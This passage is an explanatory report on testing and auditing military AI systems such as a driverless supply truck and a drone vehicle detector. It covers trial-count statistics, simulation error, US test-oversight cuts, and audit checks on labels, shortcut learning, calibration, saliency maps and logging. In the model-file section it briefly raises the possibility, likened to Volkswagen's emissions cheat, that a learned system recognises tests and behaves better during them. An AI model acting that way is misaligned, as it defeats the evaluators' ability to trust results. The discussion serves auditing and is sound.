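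Freedom to refuse is the hardest of these to check, because no instrument can measure a crew member's fear of the commander. The log helps somewhat. If it shows that nobody on a crew has refused a recommendation for a year, the system may have made no mistakes or the crew may have stopped checking. Testers can tell which by seeing whether the crew catches the planted errors.

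## Deciding how much test evidence a threshold needs

The supply truck has to stop within 4 seconds in at least 99% of attempts, and the army wants 95% confidence in that figure. At that confidence level, ten successful stops in a row support only the claim that the truck stops in time in at least 74% of attempts. Before anyone books a test track, an advisory body should calculate how many successful stops would be enough, because running that many tests sometimes costs more than any budget can cover.

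### The arithmetic of a perfect run

Let p be the failure rate that the army wants to rule out, which is 1% for the truck. A truck that fails at exactly this rate succeeds in one attempt with probability 1 − p, and in n unrelated attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The army wants such a truck to pass by luck no more than 5% of the time, which is 1 minus the confidence. Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives the number of trials:

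- (1 − p)^n = 1 − confidence
- n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up
- For the truck: ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1, so 299 stops

At 95% confidence and small failure rates, n is close to 3 ÷ p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

At one stop every five minutes, day and night, three million stops would take more than 28 years.

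The 95% describes how strict the test is. A truck that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how good the truck was likely to be before the test.

Demanding a perfect run keeps the test short but is hard on the supplier. A truck that fails once in 1,000 stops is ten times better than required, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. The army can reduce that risk by allowing a failure or two in a longer test:

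| Failures allowed | Stops needed | Chance that a truck failing once in 1,000 stops passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The parties have to choose a row before the trials start. If the army plans 299 stops but extends the test to 473 if it sees one failure, a truck with a 1% failure rate can pass at either point, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

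Suppliers also need a margin above the required detection rate. The drone's detector must find at least 90% of armoured vehicles, but one that finds exactly 90% will fail a properly sized test about 19 times in 20. A detector with a true rate of 95% has roughly an 80% chance of passing a test that uses about 180 vehicles and allows up to 11 misses.

### When 3,000 images are worth 59

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Images from one flight are related because the light, the height and often the vehicles stay the same, so under the detector's specification, each object counts only once per flight.

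Suppose a supplier tests the detector on 3,000 frames, 100 from each of 30 flights. Statisticians describe how alike the results within a flight are with a correlation, which is 0 if the frames are unrelated and 1 if every frame in a flight gives the same result. With a correlation of 0.5:

- Reduction factor: 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.5 = 50.5
- Equivalent independent observations: 3,000 ÷ 50.5 = 59

A perfect score on 3,000 unrelated images would rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, but a perfect score on 59 would rule out only 5%. Taking 200 frames per flight instead of 100 would raise the effective number of unrelated images from 59 to 60, while flying 60 flights instead of 30 would raise it to 119. Money for testing should therefore go to more flights in more places, since flights over one village in one week also resemble each other.

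The reduction factor is exact for the uncertainty of an average but only a rough guide when there are no failures, and without failures the correlation can't be estimated from the test data. The cautious choice is to count each flight as a single trial, so 30 flights without a failure rule out a failure rate of about 10% or more.

Civilian researchers face the same question with driverless cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) counts each decision by a safety monitor as one trial, instead of each camera or radar sample, and acknowledges that even successive decisions are only approximately independent. It also finds that logs that record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to be cautious. A detector's log should therefore record missed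 tanks separately from buses wrongly marked as tanks.

### Failure rates that no test can reach

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much testing software such as flight controls would need. A typical target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers would wait about ten billion hours on average for one failure. That is over a million years with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 computers running in parallel.

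They then examined two possible shortcuts. One was to measure how quickly a program improves as developers remove bugs, and extrapolate from that trend. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% after six corrections. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

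The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are unrelated, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion inputs. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm by testing that the failures are unrelated. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and two failed together once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that it was hundreds of times safer than it is. They also cited an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

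Buyers could therefore either ask for less reliability or give up measuring it by experiment, and the two engineers liked neither option. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly judged the levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification to be "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, strongly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also says that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

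The result is most severe for software that handles many inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing to the same target would take only 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to run each input, and that deciding whether an answer is correct can take longer still.

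Many military thresholds lie between these extremes. In a campaign with 41,000 friendly flights, as in Iraq in 2003, an air defence commander might want fewer than one of them to match the criteria for a hostile missile. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 123,000 independent flights without a match. Testers could not fly that many just for a test, so they would have to rely on recorded flights, which are useful only if they resemble wartime flying.

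### Using what the assessor already knows

Classical testing uses only the trial results, although assessors usually know something about a system beforehand. Bayesian methods combine that knowledge with the results to give a probability that this truck is good enough. But the assessor must first say how likely they think every possible failure rate is, which few people can honestly do.

*Conservative* Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor gives only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that this truck fails no more than once in 1,000 stops". As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the method then searches all the complete descriptions that fit this belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. For a perfect run by the truck, the sums come out like this:

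| Starting belief that the truck fails at most once in 1,000 stops | Stops needed for 95% belief that it fails less than once in 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 75% | 204 |
| 90% | 83 |

An assessor who is confident at the start can skip most of the 299 stops, while one who is undecided needs slightly more than 299. An advisory body should therefore ask what the initial 90% confidence is based on. A good service record for an earlier version of the truck would support it, but the supplier's reputation would not.

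Even with these savings, extreme claims need a very large number of trials. To show a failure rate below one in a million, an assessor who is already 90% sure that the truck is ten times better than that still needs about 830,000 trials without a failure. Later work has dealt with other weaknesses. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), for example, allows for the possibility that one failure makes the next more likely.

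### Simulation with a measured error

A computer can simulate a million stops overnight, but testers first need to know how often the simulated truck behaves differently from the real one. They can estimate this by running the same stops with both trucks. If both give the same result, stopping in time or not, in all 299 paired runs, the testers can be 95% confident that the two results differ less than 1% of the time.

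The real failure rate can't be higher than the simulated failure rate plus the rate at which simulated and real results disagree. A million simulated stops without a failure, backed by 299 successful real ones, therefore support a claim that the real failure rate is at most 1%, which the 299 real stops would have supported on their own. If a supplier reports the million simulated stops without the paired real runs, the results apply only to the simulation.

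Simulation is still useful for finding failures. If the simulated truck stops late mainly on wet downhill bends, testers know where to concentrate their real trials. Simulation can also support stronger claims where engineers understand the physics. If real stopping times differ from simulated ones by about 0.2 seconds, and the simulated truck always stops in 2.5 seconds, a 4-second limit leaves a comfortable margin. How far to trust that margin depends on how often rare large errors occur and how large they are, which a few hundred paired runs can't show.

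Brakes are easier to simulate than the appearance of a bus under trees, because a detector may respond to details of texture and haze that an artist or program did not reproduce. The team would need to measure the simulation's error separately for each type of scene, since agreement between simulated and real results in summer is poor evidence that they will agree in winter.

### Asking less of the learned part

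Engineers can also design a system so that nobody has to prove an extreme claim about its learned software. *Design for Validation*, by the NASA engineers Johnson and Butler, recommends keeping the number of interacting components low and their failures simple enough to model. Modern driverless vehicles often follow a related pattern, which Salako and Muhammad use as their example. One channel proposes an action, a checker accepts or rejects it, and a fallback takes over after a rejection.

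Suppose the truck's learned driving software makes a dangerous choice once in 1,000 decisions, and a checker misses one dangerous choice in 1,000. Together they let through one dangerous choice in a million decisions. Testing each part to a 0.1% failure rate takes 2,995 trials, or about 6,000 in total, compared with three million to test the combined system directly.

The multiplication is valid only if the checker's figure applies to the mistakes the driving software makes in practice. Dust, for example, might blind both at once. Collecting 2,995 natural mistakes would take about three million decisions, so testers have to plant mistakes instead, and these may be easier to catch. The saving is largest with a checker simple enough for engineers to establish its behavior by analysis, such as a circuit that applies the brakes when the radio goes silent.

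A checker is also awkward to score, because if it brakes and nobody gets hurt, the testers don't know whether braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, which requires detailed logs and often another simulation.

### The conditions decide the answer

The truck's requirement covers wet and dry gravel, day and night, and speeds up to 30 km/h. Suppose 5% of the test stops are on wet gravel at night, and the truck fails 15% of those and 0.2% of the others. Its average failure rate is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.94%. The truck meets a 1% limit on average but fails about one in seven stops on wet gravel at night. If the testers ran fewer of the trials in those conditions, the average failure rate would be even lower.

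A threshold for each condition prevents this, but the cost multiplies. Two surfaces, two kinds of light and three speed bands make 12 combinations:

| Test plan | Stops | Chance that a truck failing once in 1,000 stops passes |
|---|---|---|
| One limit of 1% for the average, no failures allowed | 299 | 74% |
| A limit of 1% in each of 12 conditions, no failures allowed | 3,588 | 3% |
| A limit of 1% in each of 12 conditions, up to two failures in each | 7,536 | 73% |

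The middle plan would reject almost every good truck, because each would have to be lucky 12 times. The last plan is fairer but takes 628 hours at one stop every five minutes, or about 16 weeks of 40 hours. Testing at two levels of radio interference would double that time.

A mixed requirement needs far fewer tests. The army could ask for no more than 5% failures in each condition and no more than 1% overall. If the 12 conditions occur equally often in service, 59 stops without a failure in each condition, 708 in total, would show both. The army still has to decide whether it can tolerate a truck that fails one stop in twenty on wet nights, a question that a simple average would have hidden.

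Rare objects make the drone's detector hard to test. Its specification limits false marks to 0.5% of ambulances, and showing that it meets this limit takes 598 ambulances without a false mark. Few districts have that many. Filming the same 20 from different angles produces trials that aren't independent, and using footage from another country means testing on different ambulances from those in the district. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge more generally in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that data needs "can exceed what is feasible to collect". Tests with deliberately difficult or hostile inputs also draw on the same limited testing resources.

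### Who can run and judge the trials

Large test plans need ranges, instruments and people who can recognise when a test makes a system look better than it is. In the United States, such people became scarcer in 2025. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the operational test plans of major weapons programmes and judges whether the testing was adequate, while the military services run the trials. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts across DOT&E's divisions that month, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173.

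Hegseth's memo cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO accepted that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff told GAO's auditors that they had more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

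Oversight is thinnest on the Pentagon's fast route for buying weapons, the "middle tier of acquisition". *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that Congress had provided $10.6 million for the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) to watch more of these programmes, yet the office's oversight list in February 2026 included 15 of roughly 110. DOT&E staff worried that the services could choose this route to avoid certain tests.

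Outsiders can also see less. The office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The two Democrats called on him to restore the reports and the staff. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covers both the Pentagon's argument that the cuts save money and critics' warnings of costly mistakes.

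Testing is only partly to blame for delays to weapons. Programmes often cite problems found in tests as a reason for lateness, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that late tests frequently expose plans that were unrealistic from the start. It recommended involving testers when a programme writes its acquisition strategy, testing in repeated cycles and collecting users' views throughout. The department fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. A tester who joined the truck project early could have warned the army about the 3,588 stops before it promised a delivery date.

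Simulation does not yet supply the missing test evidence. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the most expensive American weapons programmes, found that few had digital twins that fully met leading practice. A digital twin is a computer model that engineers keep updated with data from the real system. Under the Department of Defense manual on operational testing, testers are to keep an independent dataset that developers never see, but the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature.

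Britain has focused on comparing models quickly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced a platform in November 2025 that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The ministry describes it as a way to sort candidates before fuller testing. In September 2026 the ministry used the platform to open a competition for software that recognises military objects from drones in a swarm, according to its *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* notice. The first stage lasted under four weeks, and the ministry planned to have suppliers work with users and increasingly representative data in later stages.

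Trying models on a real task gives much better evidence than reading proposals, but the winner's score tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose 100 detectors each find 90% of armoured vehicles, and the arena tests them on 200 vehicles. If their errors are unrelated, the luckiest will score about 95%, and the ministry will buy a 90% detector believing it is better than the rest. The effect is smaller if the detectors tend to make the same errors. Retesting the winner on vehicles that weren't used to choose it solves this problem.

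Testing may also become easier for some systems. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because a failed trial of an uncrewed vehicle poses a different risk to human life. For example, an army can run a driverless truck at dummies overnight without putting a driver at risk.

### When the army cannot afford the trials

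Suppose the army has time for 1,000 stops before the convoy leaves and needs 3,588. The advisory body can offer four honest choices:

| Choice | Stops | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the ODD to dry gravel by day | 3 × 299 = 897 | The army can't use the trucks at night or in rain |
| Lower the claim to 95% in each condition | 12 × 59 = 708 | Commanders must plan for one late stop in twenty |
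| Add an emergency brake that works without the radio | 12 × 29 for the stop command and 12 × 29 for the brake = 696 | The trucks cost more, and the brake needs maintenance |
| Accept the risk openly | 12 × 83 = 996 | The evidence supports about 96.5%, and an official signs for the difference |

Narrowing the ODD keeps the claim strong where it applies, but it only works if people obey the limit. A convoy that meets rain halfway cannot easily leave its trucks behind, so narrowing suits systems that can recognise when they are about to leave the ODD or that a commander can do without.

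Lowering the claim is reasonable if the original 99% was only chosen as a round number, but a poor choice if it came from the hazard analysis, since soldiers on foot are in the same danger as before. The army could change how it operates to match the lower claim, for instance by keeping people 50 metres from the truck's path.

For the emergency brake, testers would rule out a failure rate of 10% or more for the stop command, then disable the command and do the same for the brake. Multiplying the two limits gives 10% × 10% = 1% for both failing. As with the checker, this works only if the brake is just as dependable when the stop command fails for real, which would not be true if a flat battery disabled both.

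Accepting the risk can be the right decision in a war. The full 3,588 stops would take more than seven working weeks, and soldiers would be driving supply trucks through ambushes in the meantime. Kapusta and colleagues point out that nobody can make a system entirely free of risk, and they judge the risk that remains against what the mission and policy allow. What the advisory body should resist is a fifth option, in which the army runs 1,000 stops and continues to advertise 99%. A short statement prevents that:

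*The truck stopped in time in 83 of 83 attempts in each of 12 conditions. This supports a success rate of 96.5% in each condition with 95% confidence. The requirement is 99%. I accept the difference for 60 days because crewed trucks are losing drivers on this route. No one shall walk ahead of the trucks. We will review the decision after 60 days or the first late stop.*

The 60 days can also produce the missing evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which operators start with limited use and extend it as safe operation accumulates. Twenty trucks that each make 30 logged stops a day would record 36,000 stops in 60 days. Many of those stops would be related, and few might happen on wet nights at full speed, so the army would still have to count them by condition. It would also have to keep the software unchanged, because stops by an earlier version are weaker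 evidence about a new one.

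## Auditing a learned perception system

An auditor can check the supply truck's emergency brake by finding the line of code that compares the length of the radio silence with the one-second limit. The drone's vehicle detector recognises a bus using numbers fitted during training, about 50 million in a mid-sized image network, so it has no such line to check. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, observe that conventional audit evidence works only where the program's logic is explicit.

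Reading the code and data formats still catches mistakes outside the model. In a public set of landmine images, the training files numbered two types of mine 0 and 1, but the overseas test files reversed the numbers, so detectors lost marks for naming a mine correctly. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) reports that swapping the numbers back raised the average score for the same detections from 10 to 35 out of 100.

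As well as the code, an auditor can examine the training data, the model, how it behaves in tests and the records it leaves in use. For each of these, the auditor needs a specific claim to check, such as "the system finds 90% of armoured vehicles when visibility is 5 km". *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) stresses that evidence that a system can cope with one kind of change, such as noise in the image, does not show that it can cope with another.

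### Training data

The auditor first asks who filmed the training images, where, when and with which camera, and whether any test images came from the same flights. The answers show how well the footage covers the operational design domain (ODD). The auditor then examines the labels, which people usually draw by hand. Labelling is slow and needs many people to review each piece of data, as Breaking Defense (2024) reported from the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery.

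Labels can be much worse than a buyer expects. Lekhak and colleagues checked all 33,771 images in the landmine set, which shows replica mines on grass and gravel. A program drew the existing boxes on each image, and the team noted every fault. They then sorted the faults into seven types, including unlabelled mines, boxes that stayed in place after the mine had left the picture, and boxes around a marker instead of the mine. Finally, they relabelled the whole set, and three reviewers voted on each changed box. In the training portion, the team removed 1,930 of the original 5,510 boxes and added 3,134 new ones.

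Five detectors trained on the original labels averaged 60 out of 100 on a standard detection score, measured against the corrected test labels. The same five designs averaged 88 when trained on the corrected labels. Part of the gain may come from one team labelling both the training and test images in the same style. But bad test labels clearly distort results. The average for the detectors trained on corrected labels fell from 88 to 43 when the team scored the same detections against the original test labels.

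Checking 33,771 images once, at ten seconds each, takes about 94 hours. An auditor can start with a random sample, sized like any other test, and demand a full relabelling if the sample's labels are poor. However, sampling is weak protection against sabotage. If someone planted 100 misleading images among 30,000, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them more than a third of the time.

Even with perfect training data, an auditor can determine only what the model could have learned. Suppliers also tend to start from a model that someone else trained on other images, as Lekhak and colleagues did with all 35 detectors they tested. The auditor may not have access to those images.

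### The model file

The most useful check on the model itself is to confirm that the one installed on the drones is the one that went through the trials. The auditor calculates a *hash* of each model file, a short digital fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes. If the hashes differ, the trial results are for a different model. If ministers have ruled out a "person" category, the auditor can also check that the model's list of categories does not include one.

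A mathematical proof can sometimes establish that no change to an image within a stated limit, such as a slight brightening of any of its pixels, would alter the system's output. Such proofs can take a lot of computing, and they cover only small changes to the images examined, far smaller than those caused by a camouflage net or a low evening sun.

Inspecting the fitted numbers is also a poor way to find deliberate deception. In 2015 regulators exposed Volkswagen for selling cars whose software recognised an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly until the test was over. Investigators could find that trick in the code. Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that a learned system could deceive in the same way, and there would be no comparable passage of code to read. The auditor's best defence is to make tests look like ordinary flights.

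### Behaviour under test

In a behaviour test, the auditor changes one condition at a time and measures the effect on the detector's output, without inspecting its internal workings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), for example, adds computer-generated fog to drone videos at ten levels of severity and scores the detector separately for small, medium and large drones. An auditor could do the same with vehicles, find the visibility at which detection falls below 90%, and then check the results for a few of the levels in real fog.

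The test images must be ones the developers have never seen, as the Pentagon's manual on operational testing requires. The US standards agency NIST took the same approach in July 2026, when it opened a platform that grades AI models on data exclusive to it, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

These tests measure performance directly, but only in conditions that the testers thought to include. The auditor therefore needs to know how such systems usually fail.

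### Recognising the field instead of the vehicle

Researchers have used MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, for more than 25 years. Modern networks identify the vehicle type correctly in about 99% of the images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the 16-pixel border that remained. The network still identified 73% of the vehicles correctly from the surrounding ground alone, compared with 10% for guessing.

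Other researchers had noticed this flaw by 2004. A newer set, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scenery and was meant to be harder. Shaya trained networks on two of the scenes and tested them on the other three:

| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
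| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing the background raised accuracy in new scenes by eight points, so the background had been misleading the network. But this explains only a small part of the collapse, because accuracy still fell by 64 points for networks that saw "vehicle only" images. One reason may be that those images were squares 80 pixels wide around vehicles that typically measured about 45 pixels, so roughly two-thirds of each image was still background. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) notes that the surroundings also change how the vehicle itself appears on radar.

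Shaya also tried a network that other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, in the hope that it would learn more about vehicles. On MSTAR, it matched the ordinary network's 99.1% on whole images but scored higher than that network on images without the vehicle, at 79%. A buyer comparing only the whole-image scores would not have seen this difference.

Shaya trained a separate network for each row of the table, so the results show how much information the background contains, but not how much a single finished detector depends on it. To find that out, an auditor can test the drone's detector on armoured vehicles in a supermarket car park, and then on an empty field that was full of armoured vehicles in the training footage. The detector should mark every armoured vehicle in the car park and nothing in the field.

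### New places, new angles and printed patterns

The landmine images also allow a test of distribution shift, because the training footage came from Italy and some of the test footage from the United States. All 35 detectors did worse on the American footage. The one that held up best fell from 88 to 80 out of 100. Most of the fast detectors from the YOLO family, which had the highest scores in Italy, scored below about 53 on the American footage. An army that relied on the Italian results would have chosen the wrong detector for the American conditions. The cause of the drop is less clear, since the American footage also differed in slope, camera position and the colour and size of the mines.

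A change of viewing angle alone can make a network misidentify vehicles. Networks that Shaya trained on radar images from a single downward angle correctly identified 83% to 89% of vehicles at that angle. Across all his combinations of training angles, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

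A camera may lose accuracy at a different rate from a radar, but the result still shows a gap in the drone detector's ODD, which gives a range of heights but no viewing angles. A drone at 1,000 metres can view a road from directly overhead or at a shallow angle. An auditor should have viewing angle added to the ODD and check that the training footage covers it. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines tools that could warn of such changes after deployment, including how long they take.

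An enemy can also deliberately alter what appears in the image. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patterns outdoors against a detector that finds vehicles from above. The patterns cut its score for the presence of a vehicle to between 20% and 34% of normal. If the score is usually 0.9 and the cut-off is 0.5, even the weaker effect lowers the score to about 0.31, so the detector misses the vehicle.

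Their result is close to a worst case, because the detector was an old design and the researchers had full knowledge of its internals, which an enemy might not have. But the arrangement of patterns that was most effective in their computer simulations was different from the one that worked best outdoors. An audit therefore needs to include some tests with printed patterns on real vehicles, and the people who design the patterns should be independent of the supplier.

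### Confidence scores

Engineers call a detector *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is correct, so that about 90% of detections scored 0.9 are right. Calibration is not guaranteed, so the auditor checks it by grouping detections by score and counting the correct ones in each group. If 200 detections score about 0.9 and only 130 of them are armoured vehicles, the detector is right 65% of the time at that score and overconfident by about 25 percentage points.

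The count has to use a realistic mix of traffic, because scores calibrated on a test set full of armoured vehicles would be far too high on an ordinary road, where a much larger share of alerts are false.

A network's scores can shift when it is used in a new place, as a recent medical study found. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained networks on X-rays from one American hospital and set the cut-offs there. At that hospital, one network detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs. At Stanford, with the same cut-off, it detected about one case in 121. The network could still rank the images fairly well, usually giving a higher score to an X-ray with fluid than to one without, but its scores for the condition had dropped below the cut-off.

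Engineers can repair that fault by resetting the cut-off, but only with correctly labelled images from the new hospital. Likewise, an army that sends its drone to another country needs labelled footage from there before analysts rely on the scores.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research showing that calibration gets worse under distribution shift even where accuracy partly holds up, though larger models with more training data tend to do better on both. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) attributes much of the overconfidence to fine visual detail, which networks use as a shortcut and which changes most between settings. In *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), two popular remedies, both methods of estimating uncertainty, did poorly at three-dimensional object detection even in familiar conditions, although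 a newer method improved on the usual correction in almost every case.

### Unfamiliar objects

When a detector is shown a kind of object it was not trained on, it may misclassify the object as something familiar or fail to detect it, according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025).

Shaya measured how often a network gives a familiar name to something it has not seen before. He trained it on 30 types of vehicle at two radar angles and on ten more types at only one of them, then tested it on those ten at the other angle, 45 degrees away. It named them correctly 9% of the time and gave 89.5% of their images the name of one of the other 30 types. It had named such images correctly 22% of the time when none of the 40 types had training images at that angle. The network had apparently learned to associate the angle with the 30 types it had seen there.

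The network could not output "unknown", so some misidentifications were inevitable. But users would have had little warning, because it identified the other 30 types correctly 69% of the time. Shaya proposes a simple safeguard that doesn't require a better network. Because the sensor's angle is always known, the system can refer an image to an analyst whenever a candidate vehicle has no training images near that angle.

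That does not help with a type of vehicle that is missing from the training data altogether. Some researchers use a second model to check the first one's marks. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) gives the example of a detector reporting a bottle as a potted plant. At one setting, the paper's filter wrongly rejected 5% of familiar objects and let through 6.6% of unfamiliar ones. Those figures come from everyday photographs, and such a filter can't recover objects that the detector ignored. For the drone, an auditor should film vehicles absent from the training data, such as a new type of harvester, and count how many the detector marks as armoured.

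### What a heat map can establish

Many suppliers offer explanations of their models' decisions, most often as *saliency maps*, heat maps like the one that traced the fishing boat's "military" score to a harpoon. An auditor who could trust such maps might spot a bad decision without knowing the right answer.

Early tests of saliency maps were discouraging. Around 2018, Adebayo and colleagues scrambled models' parameters and found that some methods still produced much the same map, so those maps could not have been explaining what the model had learned. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that the maps ranked as important, retrained the models, and found that several methods did little better than a random ranking. Other researchers altered the maps by making invisible changes to the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reviews these results and warns that tests of saliency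 maps are sensitive to choices such as what replaces the deleted pixels.

Saliency-map methods have improved. *ConEx* (2026), which highlights meaningful parts of an object instead of separate pixels, reports better scores than earlier methods on standard tests of whether a map shows the regions that drove the decision. But researchers still disagree about what the maps are for. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes that most tests neglect contrasts, such as why a model chose one label over another. If a detector marked a bus as a personnel carrier, an auditor would want to know why it chose that label over "bus".

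Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps can reveal individual errors. They examined 303,768 decisions from each of two networks, using X-rays from the original American hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They used a common mapping method that passed the scrambling test, so its maps reflected what the networks had learned. On images where radiologists had marked the same findings, the brightest point on the better network's maps fell in the right area 58% of the time, compared with 89% for the radiologists.

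The researchers then tested whether a network was more likely to be correct when its map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest. They added this information to an error detector based on the network's own confidence. It improved the detector's score by at most about 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Hanoi it made the detector for one network slightly worse, because that network had made slightly more errors when its maps were well placed at the original hospital, but made fewer in Hanoi.

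Confidence, though flawed, was more useful than map placement for filtering out wrong findings. In Hanoi, 57% of the same network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced that share to 42%, while keeping the half with the best-placed maps reduced it to 50%.

An auditor cannot learn from a map alone, however accurate, whether the model *ought* to rely on what the map highlights. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses an earlier study of X-rays in which the maps correctly showed that networks were using the markers that distinguish left from right on the film. To recognize this as a problem, somebody had to know that the markers have nothing to do with disease. Similarly, the map of the fishing boat is useful only to an officer who knows that fishermen carry harpoons.

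An auditor can still use a map to find possible faults. If the maps keep highlighting harpoons, the auditor can edit the harpoon out of 100 images and count how many classifications change from "military" to "civilian", then film real boats with and without harpoons. The approval file should contain the results of these tests, because the maps alone don't show how often the fault occurs.

### Reconstructing an engagement

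Suppose the drone's detector marks a bus, the analyst confirms it as a personnel carrier, and headquarters orders a strike. Unless the system kept the right records, investigators won't be able to tell whether the detector, the analyst, the display or a later decision was at fault.

| Record | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|
| The image exactly as the detector received it, with the drone's position and viewing angle | Whether the bus was recognisable |
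| The model's version and fingerprint, and the cut-off in force | Whether this was the approved detector |
| Every score, including those below the cut-off | Whether "bus" came a close second |
| The analyst's screen and every click | Whether the analyst looked at the picture or only at a symbol |
| The analyst's report and the later approvals | Whether anybody checked another source |
| The time of each step, from one synchronised clock | Whether the analyst confirmed the mark before the picture had loaded |

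The records should cover each component separately. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends storing the inputs and outputs of every part of an AI system, so that investigators can see how each contributed to an incident. For the drone, this would reveal a fault in the software that shrinks the camera image before the detector receives it. A checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) was written for hiring software but is nearly as useful to an army. It covers calls to outside AI services, access to the logs, ways to search them, and alerts about attempted tampering.

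Testers can check this requirement before the first flight. They pick 50 random alerts from a trial, load the stored images into the stored version of the model, and see whether the model reproduces the recorded scores. A system that fails this test will also be unable to reproduce its scores after a strike.

Ministries don't yet have a standard format for these records. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) compares existing formats for logging automated decisions and finds none that combines context, decision logic, human overrides and timing. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), international rules already require end-to-end records for vehicle software, but drones and robots have no equivalent rule, and the first will probably follow an accident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research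 Priorities* (2026) asks for similar records from AI agents so that authorised people can reconstruct what an agent did.

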